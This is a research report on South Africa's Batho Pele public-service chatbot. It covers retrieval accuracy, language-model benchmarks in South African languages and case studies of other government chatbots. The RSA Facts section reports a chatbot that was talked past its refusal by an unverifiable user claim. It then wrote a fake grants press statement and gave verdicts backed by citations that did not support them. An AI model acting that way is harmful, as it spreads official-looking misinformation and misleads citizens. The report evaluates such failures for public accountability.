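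These rates do not predict how the Batho Pele chatbot will perform. The researchers tested the products in 2024, and language models have improved much since. They also chose some of the questions to be difficult. The DPSA's collection is much smaller than American case law, so the right passage should be easier to find. But legal publishers employ editors to track which cases are still good law, and their tools still relied on overturned cases. The DPSA would have to build a similar record of its rules largely from scratch.

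*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. In a randomised trial, senior law students completed six legal tasks with the retrieval tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with no AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview, which had no legal database to search, introduced more. Both tools improved the quality of the work on most tasks. The students could check and correct the tools' output before submitting their work, so the trial measured the tool and its user together. Their position was closer to that of a trained personnel officer than to that of a job applicant who trusts the first answer.

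A search can also confuse similar documents, which is the problem with the two circulars numbered 6. Reuter, Lingenberg, Liepiņa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, studied searches that returned a passage from the wrong document, which happens often in collections of contracts and policies built from the same standard wording. They added a short summary of the whole document to each of its passages before turning them into vectors, and this greatly reduced these mismatches. A general summary worked better than one designed with legal experts. The method takes little computing and would suit the DPSA's files, where dozens of annexures have titles such as "Annexure A" and little else to identify them. A summary would not show that a document had been repealed unless its writer already knew.

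## Tests of language models in South African languages

Fewer than one in ten South Africans speak English at home, so if the chatbot does work in nine languages, many questions could come in isiZulu, Sepedi or Afrikaans. Without test results from the makers, the best evidence is how Llama and other language models perform in the same languages.

### The official languages and the unnamed nine

*MzansiText and MzansiLM*, a 2026 paper by Lombard, Mawere and colleagues at the University of Cape Town, gives the latest census shares for South Africa's eleven written official languages. The researchers also gathered text in all eleven to train a small language model. The amount they found, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), is a rough guide to how much text in each language other models were trained on. The last column of the table shows whether a language is in FLORES-200, a set of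 sentences in about 200 languages for testing translation.

| Language | Share of home speakers | Training text found, million tokens | In FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 24.4% | 320 | Yes |
| isiXhosa | 16.3% | 152 | Yes |
| Afrikaans | 10.6% | 2,476 | Yes |
| Sepedi (Northern Sotho) | 10.0% | 6.7 | Yes |
| English | 8.7% | 741 (a small part of what exists) | Yes |
| Setswana | 8.3% | 10.1 | Yes |
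| Sesotho | 7.8% | 97.6 | Yes |
| Xitsonga | 4.7% | 3.0 | Yes |
| siSwati | 2.8% | 1.9 | Yes |
| Tshivenda | 2.5% | 1.9 | No |
| isiNdebele | 1.7% | 0.8 | No |
| South African Sign Language | No figure found | None | No |

More people speak Sepedi at home than Sesotho, but the researchers found about fifteen times as much text in Sesotho.

The makers have not named the chatbot's nine languages, but the table suggests one explanation for the number. FLORES-200 includes nine of South Africa's official languages and leaves out Tshivenda and isiNdebele. Meta created it to test its translation model NLLB-200 ("No Language Left Behind"), so the model should cover the same nine. A developer who combined Llama with NLLB-200 would get nine South African languages without having to choose them.

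This is only a possible explanation, because neither the department nor Meta has said that the chatbot uses NLLB-200. TechCabal mentioned the translation model in its report on Nigeria's GovGuide, but did not say that GovGuide uses it.

The makers could also have meant nine African languages in addition to English and Afrikaans, since the other nine of the eleven written languages all belong to the Bantu family. The chatbot would then cover Tshivenda and isiNdebele. The first explanation is slightly more likely, because the Nigerian project's four languages include English. About 2.5 million people speak Tshivenda or isiNdebele at home, and the department could tell them whether the chatbot works in their language by publishing the list.

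### Answering directly or through English

English is the only official language of South Africa that Meta lists as supported for Llama 3.1 or Llama 4. The Llama 3.1 model card lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, and Llama 4 adds Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Llama can write in other languages because its training text included many more, but Meta does not vouch for the results.

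One way for a chatbot built on Llama to deal with this gap is to answer directly, with the model reading the isiZulu question and the English passages and writing its answer in isiZulu. Retrieval also has to work across languages, since the embedding model must give an isiZulu question about sick leave a vector close to that of an English passage on the subject. If the embedding model was trained on little isiZulu, it may miss the right circular before Llama starts to write.

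Direct answers can also be in the wrong language. For the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to identify the language of each reply. The model replied reliably in Swahili, but when prompted in Sotho or siSwati it often refused, misunderstood or switched to English. The measure is rough because the software can mistake one language for a closely related one. However, the problem has occurred in practice, when RSA Facts, a separate South African government chatbot, answered an isiZulu question in English.

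The other way is to translate the question into English, find the passages and answer in English, then translate the answer back. The model then does its hardest work in the language it knows best. Answers should also be more consistent, since someone asking in Setswana and someone asking in isiXhosa would get translations of the same kind of English answer. The drawback is that there are three steps, and each can go wrong. Suppose each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is then:

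0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

A chatbot that answered 90% of English questions correctly would therefore answer fewer than 75% correctly in isiZulu. It would reach 90% in isiZulu only if each step were right about 96.5% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. An unusual term such as "occupation specific dispensation" might cause trouble at every step. Overall accuracy could be as high as 90% if all three steps failed on the same questions, and would be 70% if each step failed on different ones. The 90% accuracy assumed for each step is only an illustration, but with that figure and independent errors, direct answering is better if it gets more than 73% of questions right.

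No known published study compares the two methods in South African languages, but the translation steps have been tested. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tests since extended to newer models, scored machine translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched human ones.

| System | From African languages | Into African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9 | 25.1 |
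| GPT-4o | 40.7 | 35.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 47.8 | 40.4 |

These are averages over dozens of languages, so they do not predict the result for isiZulu, but they suggest that translating the answer back is harder than translating the question. That is unfortunate because the user acts on the answer. A translation of the rule on clerks' experience could leave out the condition about supervisory duties and still read well. NLLB-200 did better than Llama in both directions despite being much smaller, so if Juicetel or Meta combined the two, that was a sensible choice.

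### Scores in African languages

AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but a shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, allows the clearest comparison with English. AfroBench-Lite has seven tasks in 14 African languages, three of them South African (isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sesotho). The African scores in the table are averages over all 14. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but the translation score measures how close the output is to a human translation.

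| Task | Items per language | Llama 3.1 70B, English | Llama 3.1 70B, African | Llama 4, African | GPT-4.1, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising which of 40 requests a user is making | 640 | 84.5 | 36.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| Naming the topic of a sentence | 204 | 88.3 | 61.9 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 600 | 59.5 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 900 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 24.6 | 64.8 |
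| General knowledge | 500 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 15.8 | 60.2 |
| School mathematics | 250 | 86.8 | 26.5 | 65.0 | 59.9 |
| Translation | 1,012 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| Average | | 80.0 | 39.9 | 49.7 | 67.0 |

Llama 3.1 scored half as high in African languages as in English. The gap was widest in mathematics. It was also very wide in reading comprehension, which is worrying for a chatbot whose main job is to read passages. In the reading comprehension test, the model gets a passage and chooses from four answers.

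Llama 4's average is misleading, probably because the testing software failed to recognise its answers in two tasks. Even in English, the model scored only 25% in reading comprehension and 11.2% in general knowledge, although random guessing would give 25% on questions with four options. It also solved 97.6% of the English mathematics problems, so it could almost certainly read the questions. Without those two tasks, Llama 4 averages 61.6 in African languages, compared with 38.7 for Llama 3.1 and 68.8 for GPT-4.1. By this measure, Llama 4 closed most of the gap between Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, one of the best commercial models of early 2025, but still scored 17 points lower than it did in English.

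If the Batho Pele chatbot uses one of the smaller Llama 3 models, which are cheaper to run, it may score even lower than Llama 3.1 70B. In the full AfroBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 29.3, compared with 43.3 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Another AfroBench test is closer to what the chatbot does. The model is given a question in an African language, such as isiZulu, and a passage in English or French, and must pick out the shortest piece of text that answers the question. Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.0 and GPT-4o scored 43.4, while Aya-101, a smaller open model fine-tuned for about 100 languages, scored 62.5. The scores depend heavily on how the researchers word the instructions, and a correct answer in a full sentence may lose marks for being too long. Some of the questions may also have been in Aya-101's training data, which Ojo and colleagues could not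 rule out for any of the models. Even so, the best general model may not be the best at reading English circulars for an isiZulu speaker.

### Differences between the languages

An average over 14 languages is a poor guide to any one of them. Azime and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topics of isiZulu sentences about as well as those of English sentences. Across the 14 languages, GPT-4o's scores relative to English tended to be higher for languages with more text online. The correlation was 0.85 for identifying topics and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The researchers treated this pattern with caution because they had tested so few languages. If it holds in South Africa, isiZulu and isiXhosa speakers would get better answers than siSwati speakers, and Afrikaans speakers might get the best answers after English speakers.

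Azime and colleagues put Sepedi, isiZulu, Afrikaans and Sesotho in their top category, "fully ready", and Setswana, isiXhosa, Xitsonga and siSwati one level lower. These categories are meant for choosing which languages to include in safety tests. They also take account of the number of speakers and whether a country has an AI policy, so a high rating doesn't mean that language models perform well in a language. The Cape Town researchers told ITWeb that mainstream AI systems often give inaccurate or incomplete answers to questions in Sepedi or isiNdebele.

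Some South African languages have few tests. AfroBench tests isiZulu with 14 of its 22 datasets and isiXhosa with 13, but Setswana with only five, which cover translation, names and parts of speech. None of the five tests whether a model can answer a question in Setswana. Tshivenda appears in a single translation test. AfroBench includes the Zimbabwean language called Ndebele, but not South Africa's isiNdebele.

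### Improving on the basic model

Juicetel may have trained Llama further, so the chatbot could score higher than plain Llama. Earlier attempts at further training have had mixed results. AfroLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training in isiZulu, isiXhosa and four other languages, averaged 19.3 on AfroBench, well below the original's 28.6. LLaMaX, which adapted the same model to about 100 languages, scored slightly higher than the original, at 30.0. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports much better results for a third adaptation, which had the best scores among comparable models on a set of African-language reasoning tests. On AfroBench-Lite, however, the same family of models averaged 21.0 in African languages and only 31.3 in English. The low English score suggests that the extra training made the model worse at following instructions, or that its developers never trained it to follow them.

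Training for one narrow task seems more dependable. Lombard and colleagues built a model with 125 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 70B. After they trained it to turn structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, it scored 20.65 for overlap with human-written sentences, against 8.9 for the 13-billion-parameter Aya. When trained on many tasks at once, it scored zero on the same test. A small model might therefore handle a fixed job, such as recognising that a question in isiXhosa is about leave, while a larger one writes the answer.

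The best current models also do considerably better than one might expect from the Llama scores. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested the translation of science summaries into or out of six African languages, including isiZulu and Sepedi. On single sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 68.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 68.0, on a scale that estimates how well a translation preserves the meaning. NLLB, a free translation model, reached 67.3 after extra training. On whole documents, the best score fell to 48.3. The scoring method suits sentences better, which may explain part of the fall, but a chatbot's answer is usually a paragraph or more and has to use terms consistently throughout.

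DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 75.2%, in *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a harder test of knowledge in 29 languages. Most of those languages have far more text than isiZulu, so the average may be a poor guide to how well the model would do in isiZulu. Some other models scored as low as 0.6% in certain African languages. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would earn more than that, so those models must often have failed to give a usable answer. DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, so a government that wants to run a model on its own computers is not limited to Llama.

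### Administrative vocabulary

None of these benchmarks covers the rules of the South African public service. AfroBench's main general-knowledge test covers only five subjects, and its questions are translated from an American test. *Lugha-Llama* warns that such translations carry cultural bias and that some subjects favour Western and American knowledge. A model's score may therefore depend partly on facts that South African public servants don't need in their work.

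Multiple-choice tests also hide problems, because a model can pick the right option from four without being able to produce the right term. Official answers about pay or discipline depend on exact terms, and a model could do well on general knowledge yet use the same isiZulu word for a determination and a directive. Many of the test instructions are also in English, which gives the model more help than a citizen's isiZulu question would.

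Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) study official vocabulary in *Mafoko*, a project to collect term lists produced by South African departments and universities. They note that the Tshivenda word for "register" is *ridzhisitara* in mathematics but *redzhistara* in elections. To test whether the lists help, they had two models translate 20 English sentences about elections, from a government leaflet and a presidential address, into Tshivenda. They first asked for a translation without giving the models any terms. Then they searched an official list of 576 election terms for words in each sentence and gave the models the matching entries, much as a retrieval system supplies passages from circulars.

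| Model | Without term list | With term list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0 | 36.9 |

The scores measure overlap with a human translation, mostly in short strings of letters, which is fairer to languages that build long words from many parts. Both models improved by a third or more, but the results were still poor. Twenty sentences are too few for precise conclusions, both models are small and now old, and Tshivenda is one of the hardest cases because so little text exists in it. An improvement this large is still encouraging because it required no new training.

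The DPSA could use the same method for its own vocabulary, whichever nine languages the chatbot covers. Mafoko contains more than 25,000 entries, many in eleven languages, from fields such as finance, law, health and labour statistics. Much of this material was previously in PDFs that software could not easily use. Marivate and colleagues do not list personnel administration among the fields, so the department would probably have to draw up the terms for grading, acting allowances and occupation specific dispensations itself, and have speakers of each language agree on them.

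## What happened when other government chatbots were put to use

Five chatbots that governments have released give a better idea of how such systems behave in use than benchmarks do. Benchmarks test only the language model, but a government chatbot also depends on its documents, its instructions and the people asking the questions, so a model that scores well can still give bad advice.

| Chatbot | Owner | Meant for | Built on | Who tested it |
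|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket Bot | Namibia's Office of the Prime Minister | Civil servants and job seekers | Nothing found | A master's student |
| GovGuide Nigeria | Nigeria's communications ministry | Citizens | Meta's Llama | No test found |
| RSA Facts | South Africa's government communication service | Citizens | Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Journalists |
| GOV.UK Chat | Britain's Government Digital Service | Citizens and businesses | Anthropic's Claude | Its makers and a consumer group |
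| MyCity chatbot | New York City | Business owners | Microsoft's AI services | Journalists |

### Namibia's guide for civil servants

The Pocket Bot is the closest of the five to the Batho Pele chatbot in purpose. Namibia's Office of the Prime Minister released it with UNESCO in late 2023 as the digital successor to a printed guide. It answers questions about employment policies, procedures and conditions in the civil service, which is roughly what the Batho Pele chatbot covers in its first phase.

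For a master's thesis at the Namibia University of Science and Technology, *Assessing the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Delivering Public Information*, Nassauw (2025) interviewed 20 civil servants in Windhoek about the chatbot owned by Namibia's Office of the Prime Minister. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and combined open questions with ratings on a fixed scale. Eight participants worked for the gender ministry, six for the education ministry, three for the Auditor-General and three for the Office of the Prime Minister.

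Most of the 20 participants thought the chatbot's answers were accurate. Ten rated them "accurate and complete" and four "very accurate and complete", while six were neutral and two found them "not so accurate". These figures add up to 22, so at least one must be wrong. Even if both extra ratings were favourable, 12 of the 20 participants rated the answers accurate. They trusted the chatbot most on subjects such as leave and benefits. On complicated policy questions, most rated it average or poor, and many checked its answers against other sources.

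Nassauw measured participants' opinions of the chatbot rather than the accuracy of its answers. Some participants had used it to clarify the public procurement act, but another complained that it had no information on procurement. Both could be right if it can answer some procurement questions and not others. Testing the chatbot on a short list of such questions, with answers taken from the act, would have shown how far it could be trusted. Nassauw did ask participants to demonstrate typical questions during the interviews, but the thesis does not include a count of correct answers.

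Some participants may also have had a different tool in mind. A few comments mentioned mathematics problems, scholarly debates and subscription limits, which fit a general chatbot such as ChatGPT better than a government guide to employment conditions. If two or three of the 20 participants were thinking of another product, the ratings would be even less reliable.

The findings on awareness and training are firmer, because people usually know whether they have been trained. About a year after the launch, many participants reported that colleagues had never heard of the chatbot. One complained that the Office of the Prime Minister had launched it without training or induction sessions, and another that it was hard to find on the website. Nassauw thought low awareness had also made it hard to recruit participants, who were supposed to have used the chatbot at least three times. Buthelezi listed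 training among the tasks still to be done after his own launch, so the DPSA could easily run into the same problem.

Participants wanted more complete information, updates whenever policies changed, and a chatbot that asked for clarification when it did not understand. They also suggested adding local languages and an offline version. The Batho Pele chatbot could meet the request for local languages if all nine of its languages work well, but this would not help officials who have never heard of it.

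### GovGuide and the division of work

GovGuide Nigeria came about in the most similar way to Batho Pele AI. It also brought together Meta, a ministry and a local company, and it also runs on Llama. Accounts differ on who built it. TechCabal reported that Meta did, in partnership with the others. However, Oparada (2026) reported in *FG, Meta Launch AI Chatbot 'GovGuide' to Help Nigerians Access Government Services*, for the news site Legit.ng, that Sade Dada, Meta's head of public policy, credited the local company, Publica AI. According to News Ghana, Publica AI also credited the ministry, the state's AI centre and hundreds of people who contributed to the language work.

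Dada's version seems the most reliable, because Meta gave away credit it could have claimed. But crediting a local firm also suits a company that promotes open models, so this is not quite settled. If Dada was right, it is a little more likely that Juicetel built the South African chatbot and Meta supplied the model and support.

The reports also disagree about whether GovGuide is available on WhatsApp. TechCabal and Oparada describe a web interface, while News Ghana adds that people can use it on WhatsApp. Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, spoke of platforms already familiar to Nigerians, and Publica AI's chief executive spoke of channels they use daily. Both descriptions sound more like WhatsApp than a new website, but neither man named WhatsApp in the remarks Oparada reported. Publica AI may have planned a WhatsApp version that was not ready at launch.

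The difference could determine whether people with slow connections use the service. A government that used WhatsApp would depend on Meta for access to its users as well as for the language model. Such dependence is a sensitive subject in South Africa, where GovChat, a company that ran a messaging service for the government, fought Meta over access to WhatsApp.

The Nigerian ministry described GovGuide as "fully operational" when it launched in May 2026. More than six months later, there are no known figures for how many people use it, how many questions they ask or how many answers are correct, and no known outside test. So although GovGuide is the project most similar to the Batho Pele chatbot, it provides almost no evidence about how well such a chatbot works.

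### RSA Facts

RSA Facts has a different purpose from the Batho Pele chatbot, but it belongs to the same government and was in public use within three months of the DPSA chatbot's launch. The Government Communication and Information System (GCIS) runs it to help citizens recognise misinformation. In May 2026 Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, Minister in the Presidency, told Parliament of plans for a fact-checking website where people could look up known fakes. allAfrica's *Government Outlines Measures to Combat Fake News and AI-Driven Misinformation* (2026) quotes her as wanting GCIS to be "the anchor of the truth". RSA Facts probably grew out of that plan.

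It uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building chatbots, and answers questions by searching the government's main website and SAnews. This is a form of retrieval, but those sites are a much larger and more varied collection than the DPSA's rules.

Cedras (2026) tested the chatbot for the South African news site GroundUp in late October, in the week before local government elections, and reported the results in *Government's new anti-misinformation chatbot generates misinformation*. The worst result was a false press statement in the name of SASSA, the grants agency, announcing that the Social Relief of Distress grant would rise from R370 to R1,500 a month on 1 November. It had a headline, a date and the agency's real telephone number, but no warning that it was untrue. The chatbot first refused and offered to write a fact-check instead, but it wrote the statement after the tester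 made a claim about himself that it could not verify. GroundUp got the chatbot to produce similar statements several times.

In a separate conversation, the chatbot correctly gave the grant as R370 until the end of March 2027. It could find the right figure, so better retrieval would not have prevented the false statement. The problem was what the chatbot would write and for whom.

The DPSA has a similar risk to consider, because its chatbot is meant mainly for officials. If the chatbot does more for officials than for the public, it needs a secure login, since anyone can claim to be an official. If it also drafts documents, an impostor could use it to write a false circular about pay or leave in the department's usual format, which could spread among hundreds of thousands of public servants before the department noticed. It is unclear from public accounts whether the chatbot requires a login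 or drafts documents.

RSA Facts also gave one-word verdicts on whether political parties were corrupt when GroundUp demanded them, and its answers about one party changed between conversations. It linked to official pages as evidence, but the pages did not support the verdicts. For one party, the citations included a Constitutional Court judgment and a report by the Public Protector, the state's ombudsman. A reader who saw these citations but did not open them would have had good reason to believe the answer.

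GroundUp also asked RSA Facts who had created it. The chatbot named two officials of a district municipality in Mpumalanga and gave an email address, all of which it had found in a government contact directory. There was no sign that either official was involved. The chatbot's search probably returned its best match even though no page contained the answer, which is a common problem. Similarly, when GroundUp asked for a summary of an unrelated website, the chatbot summarised the government's home page and presented that as the answer.

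RSA Facts did well on several other questions. It correctly rejected rumours that the Department of Home Affairs would cancel all identity documents issued before 2020 and that the finance minister had resigned. It refused to send people to a fake grant website, gave the real address and warned about sites that steal applicants' details. It also refused to announce that the elections had been postponed. Cedras acknowledged that it often got things right but gave no totals, so the test does not show how often it fails.

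The chatbot was still a pilot, and its page contained template text and testimonials that appeared to come from invented people. Anyone could also connect to the chatbot from another website, using message capacity that GCIS pays for. A routine check before release would have revealed both problems, yet the government's main website and social media accounts already linked to the page.

No reply from GCIS has been found. GroundUp's article, which allAfrica republished in full, contains no comment from the agency and does not indicate whether GroundUp asked for one. Three weeks later, on 20 November, Kenny Morolong, a deputy minister in the Presidency, spoke about AI at a Meta summit for governments in Johannesburg. According to allAfrica's *Morolong Maps Out a Digital-First Public Service* (2026), he wanted a named official to remain accountable for whatever the government publishes with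 AI, including translations. He also argued that people need a way to reach a person when an automated answer doesn't help them, and that the government should issue corrections through the same channels as the original mistakes.

The remarks by Morolong that allAfrica reported did not mention RSA Facts, so they are not a response, but they are still a useful standard. Neither GCIS nor the DPSA appears to have named the official responsible for its chatbot.

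### GOV.UK Chat

Britain has published much more about its chatbot than any other government here has about its own. GOV.UK Chat answers questions on tax, benefits, driving and other subjects using about 80,000 pages of official guidance. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and released the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app almost three years later.

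The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of early testing. The first three involved only government staff, some of whom tried to make the chatbot misbehave. About a dozen users took part in the fourth phase and 1,000 invited users in the fifth. The team evaluated the results of each phase before deciding what to do next.

Most of the 157 survey respondents liked the GOV.UK chatbot, but experts judged its answers not accurate enough for GOV.UK. The team kept working on it instead of releasing it to everyone. The team had also noticed that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An official chatbot named after Batho Pele could inspire the same trust, particularly after a minister has called it a source of reliable knowledge.

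Two public pilots followed, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results.

| Stage | Users | Questions | Found it useful | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited | No figure found | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
| Website pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | No figure found | No figure found |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% | 64% |

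Accuracy rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest figure, from March 2026. The team attributed the rise to its data scientists' work and to better language models. Assessors, including subject experts and automated tools, counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers they rejected were incomplete rather than false.

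User ratings hardly changed between the first and the latest pilot. The app survey appears to have had only 45 responses, so its margin of error is wide:

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 45) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points

The share of app users who found the chatbot useful could therefore have been anywhere from 60% to 86%, a range wide enough to hide a real improvement. Users may also not have noticed that the answers were better. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule can judge whether the reply is quick and clear, but usually can't tell whether it leaves out an exception. This is another reason to be cautious about the Namibian ratings.

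The accuracy figure also needs to be read with the answer rate. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions that fell within its scope. If the 90% applies only to questions that it answered, the share of in-scope questions that received a fully accurate answer was:

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79, or 79%

Another 12% received no answer and about 9% received a flawed one. A personnel officer who gets no answer loses a few minutes, but a flawed answer about someone's pay could lead to a grievance.

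The chatbot resisted misuse better than RSA Facts. Users in the two pilots made 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and its safeguards stopped all of them. A standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 3/508, or 0.6%, for the true success rate. This limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, and more skilled attackers might succeed more often. It also assumes that the team recognised every successful attempt.

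#### Rules for release

Several of the team's rules would suit the DPSA. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the chatbot: keeping to the retrieved guidance, answering relevant questions and handling others properly, accuracy, completeness, consistency, and avoiding embarrassing or inappropriate output. Every change had to improve at least one of these without making another worse, so a change that produced more answers but also more mistakes would fail.

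When the guidance does not fully answer a question, the chatbot is supposed to either give a partial answer and say that it is incomplete, or give no answer. It asks users to clarify ambiguous questions, as some of the Namibian civil servants wanted. It does not give advice, and separate checks screen both the user's question and the finished answer.

The team also filters GOV.UK pages to favour authoritative and current ones over old documents, and it worked with content specialists to weight each type of document in the ranking. In the earlier example of the clerk's two years' experience, a similar system would rank the directive above the outdated guide and the job advertisement. But GOV.UK already had suitable information about each page's type and date, while the DPSA's files often have unclear titles and, in at least one case, the wrong year.

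The first pilot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the current version uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The team told a reader of its blog that it had also tested open models and had chosen the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. It did not name the open models, so its reply is little evidence about Llama in particular. Choosing for accuracy meant slower answers, which took 10.7 seconds on average. Satisfaction rose in tests that simulated faster answers.

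#### Use since the release

The Government Digital Service released the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that the team could watch how it performed (Government Digital Service, 2026). *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that by the official announcement on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had used it and asked more than 15,000 questions, and that it had performed as well as in the latest pilot. If all of those questions were within scope, the pilot's rates would imply about 1,300 flawed answers in seven weeks.

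Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. That share is low, but users had to opt in and hardly anyone had heard of the chatbot. In July, the government's director for GOV.UK products mentioned only "thousands of people" in the post *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026). No later accuracy figure has been found.

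The government also hopes to reduce calls to its helplines. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. This is an estimate, and the government has not shown that calls have fallen since the release. Some people may still phone to confirm what the chatbot told them.

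In the best outside test, reported in *Government launches AI chatbot*, a writer for the consumer group Which? asked tax questions that the group often receives from readers. The chatbot repeatedly declined to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer reworded the question. On rental income, it got the basic rules and deadlines right but left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also didn't mention new reporting rules for landlords, although it explained them in detail when asked directly.

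These omissions resemble the mistake the Batho Pele chatbot might make about clerks' experience, which is to give a correct general rule without its condition. Officials who already knew about the condition could ask about it, but they would have less need of the chatbot.

GOV.UK Chat tells users to check its answers and links each point to its source. However, Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that people who navigate an Android phone with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's replies, according to the government's March 2026 accessibility statement. The app also requires a fairly recent phone, which would exclude many more people in South Africa than in Britain.

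GOV.UK Chat differs most sharply from the South African project in its approach to languages. It does not offer translation because, according to Which?, the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers will be accurate. The DPSA announced nine languages at launch and has published no results for any of them. Its choice is understandable, since a chatbot that worked only in English would exclude many of the people Batho Pele is meant to serve. But the DPSA could hold back its weakest languages until it can vouch for them, as the British team is doing with translation.

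### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup, a technology news site, found that it was giving unlawful advice. It told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash. The city kept it online with stronger warnings. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and announced that month that he would shut it down.

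The language models behind those answers are now very old, so the errors are a poor guide to what a chatbot would get wrong today. The type of question is still relevant, because business owners asked MyCity what the law allowed them to do, and personnel officers might ask the DPSA's chatbot the same kind of thing. A wrong "yes" can lead someone to break the law.

The city left the chatbot running for almost two years after The Markup's report, until a new mayor decided to end it. The DPSA has not published any level of error at which it would suspend the Batho Pele chatbot.

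### Probes, pilots and interviews

Journalists need only one good example to show that a failure is possible. When GroundUp tested RSA Facts, it got the same false statement about grants more than once, which is strong evidence that RSA Facts lacked an important safeguard. But reporters look for failures, and the most striking ones make the best stories, so their articles cannot provide an error rate.

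Their results also go out of date quickly. On 29 September 2026 the United States government launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about federal services and policy. Cameron's *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*, in the New York Times, reported that the chatbot cited official sources that contradicted the president's claims on subjects such as election fraud and tariffs. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that within two days it had stopped addressing some political questions, including ones about past elections. Repeating the first test would then have given different results. GCIS may likewise have changed RSA Facts since October.

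The makers of a chatbot can measure error rates because they have all the conversations. The British team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in its app pilot. A random sample of that size would give a margin of error of only about 1.6 percentage points on an accuracy of 90%. The larger uncertainty comes from the makers deciding what counts as accurate and which results to publish. The British team's figures are more believable because it had earlier admitted that its chatbot was not good enough. But makers can withhold bad results, so the absence of figures from Nigeria and the DPSA could mean that nobody ran a test or that the results were poor.

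University researchers have less reason to overstate how well a chatbot works, and they publish their methods, so readers can tell that Nassauw's ratings do not add up. Interviews can also explain why people ignore a tool that works, which an accuracy score or a journalist's test cannot. But researchers have limited access. Nassauw received ethical clearance only a month and a half before the thesis was due and had to rely mainly on what 20 people remembered. A researcher could produce much stronger evidence with a random sample of real conversations and a personnel specialist to check the answers against the rules in force. None of these five chatbots seems to have a published evaluation of this kind.

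## Trials with officials and surveys of South African users

The DPSA expects its chatbot to help officials give quicker and more consistent answers. The best test of that is a randomised trial, which assigns staff at random to work with or without an assistant. No such trial of the Batho Pele chatbot is known, but researchers in the United States, Ireland and Britain have run trials with public employees and charity advisers. South African researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions.

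### Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, whose job resembles a personnel officer's. They help people apply for food aid and a dozen or more other programmes, each with its own rules. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food aid in California. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government auditors often find, and two specialists confirmed the correct answer to each. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only elderly or disabled clients could. The South African rule on clerks' experience similarly depends on whether the post is supervisory.

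The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how often each caseworker's chatbot was right.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

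The suggestions added an average of 21 percentage points across all levels. The 80–93% row is the most relevant to the DPSA, because real chatbots tend to fall in that range. A chatbot that the American company Nava had built for these caseworkers answered 85% of the questions correctly, and GOV.UK Chat's latest accuracy figure is 90%.

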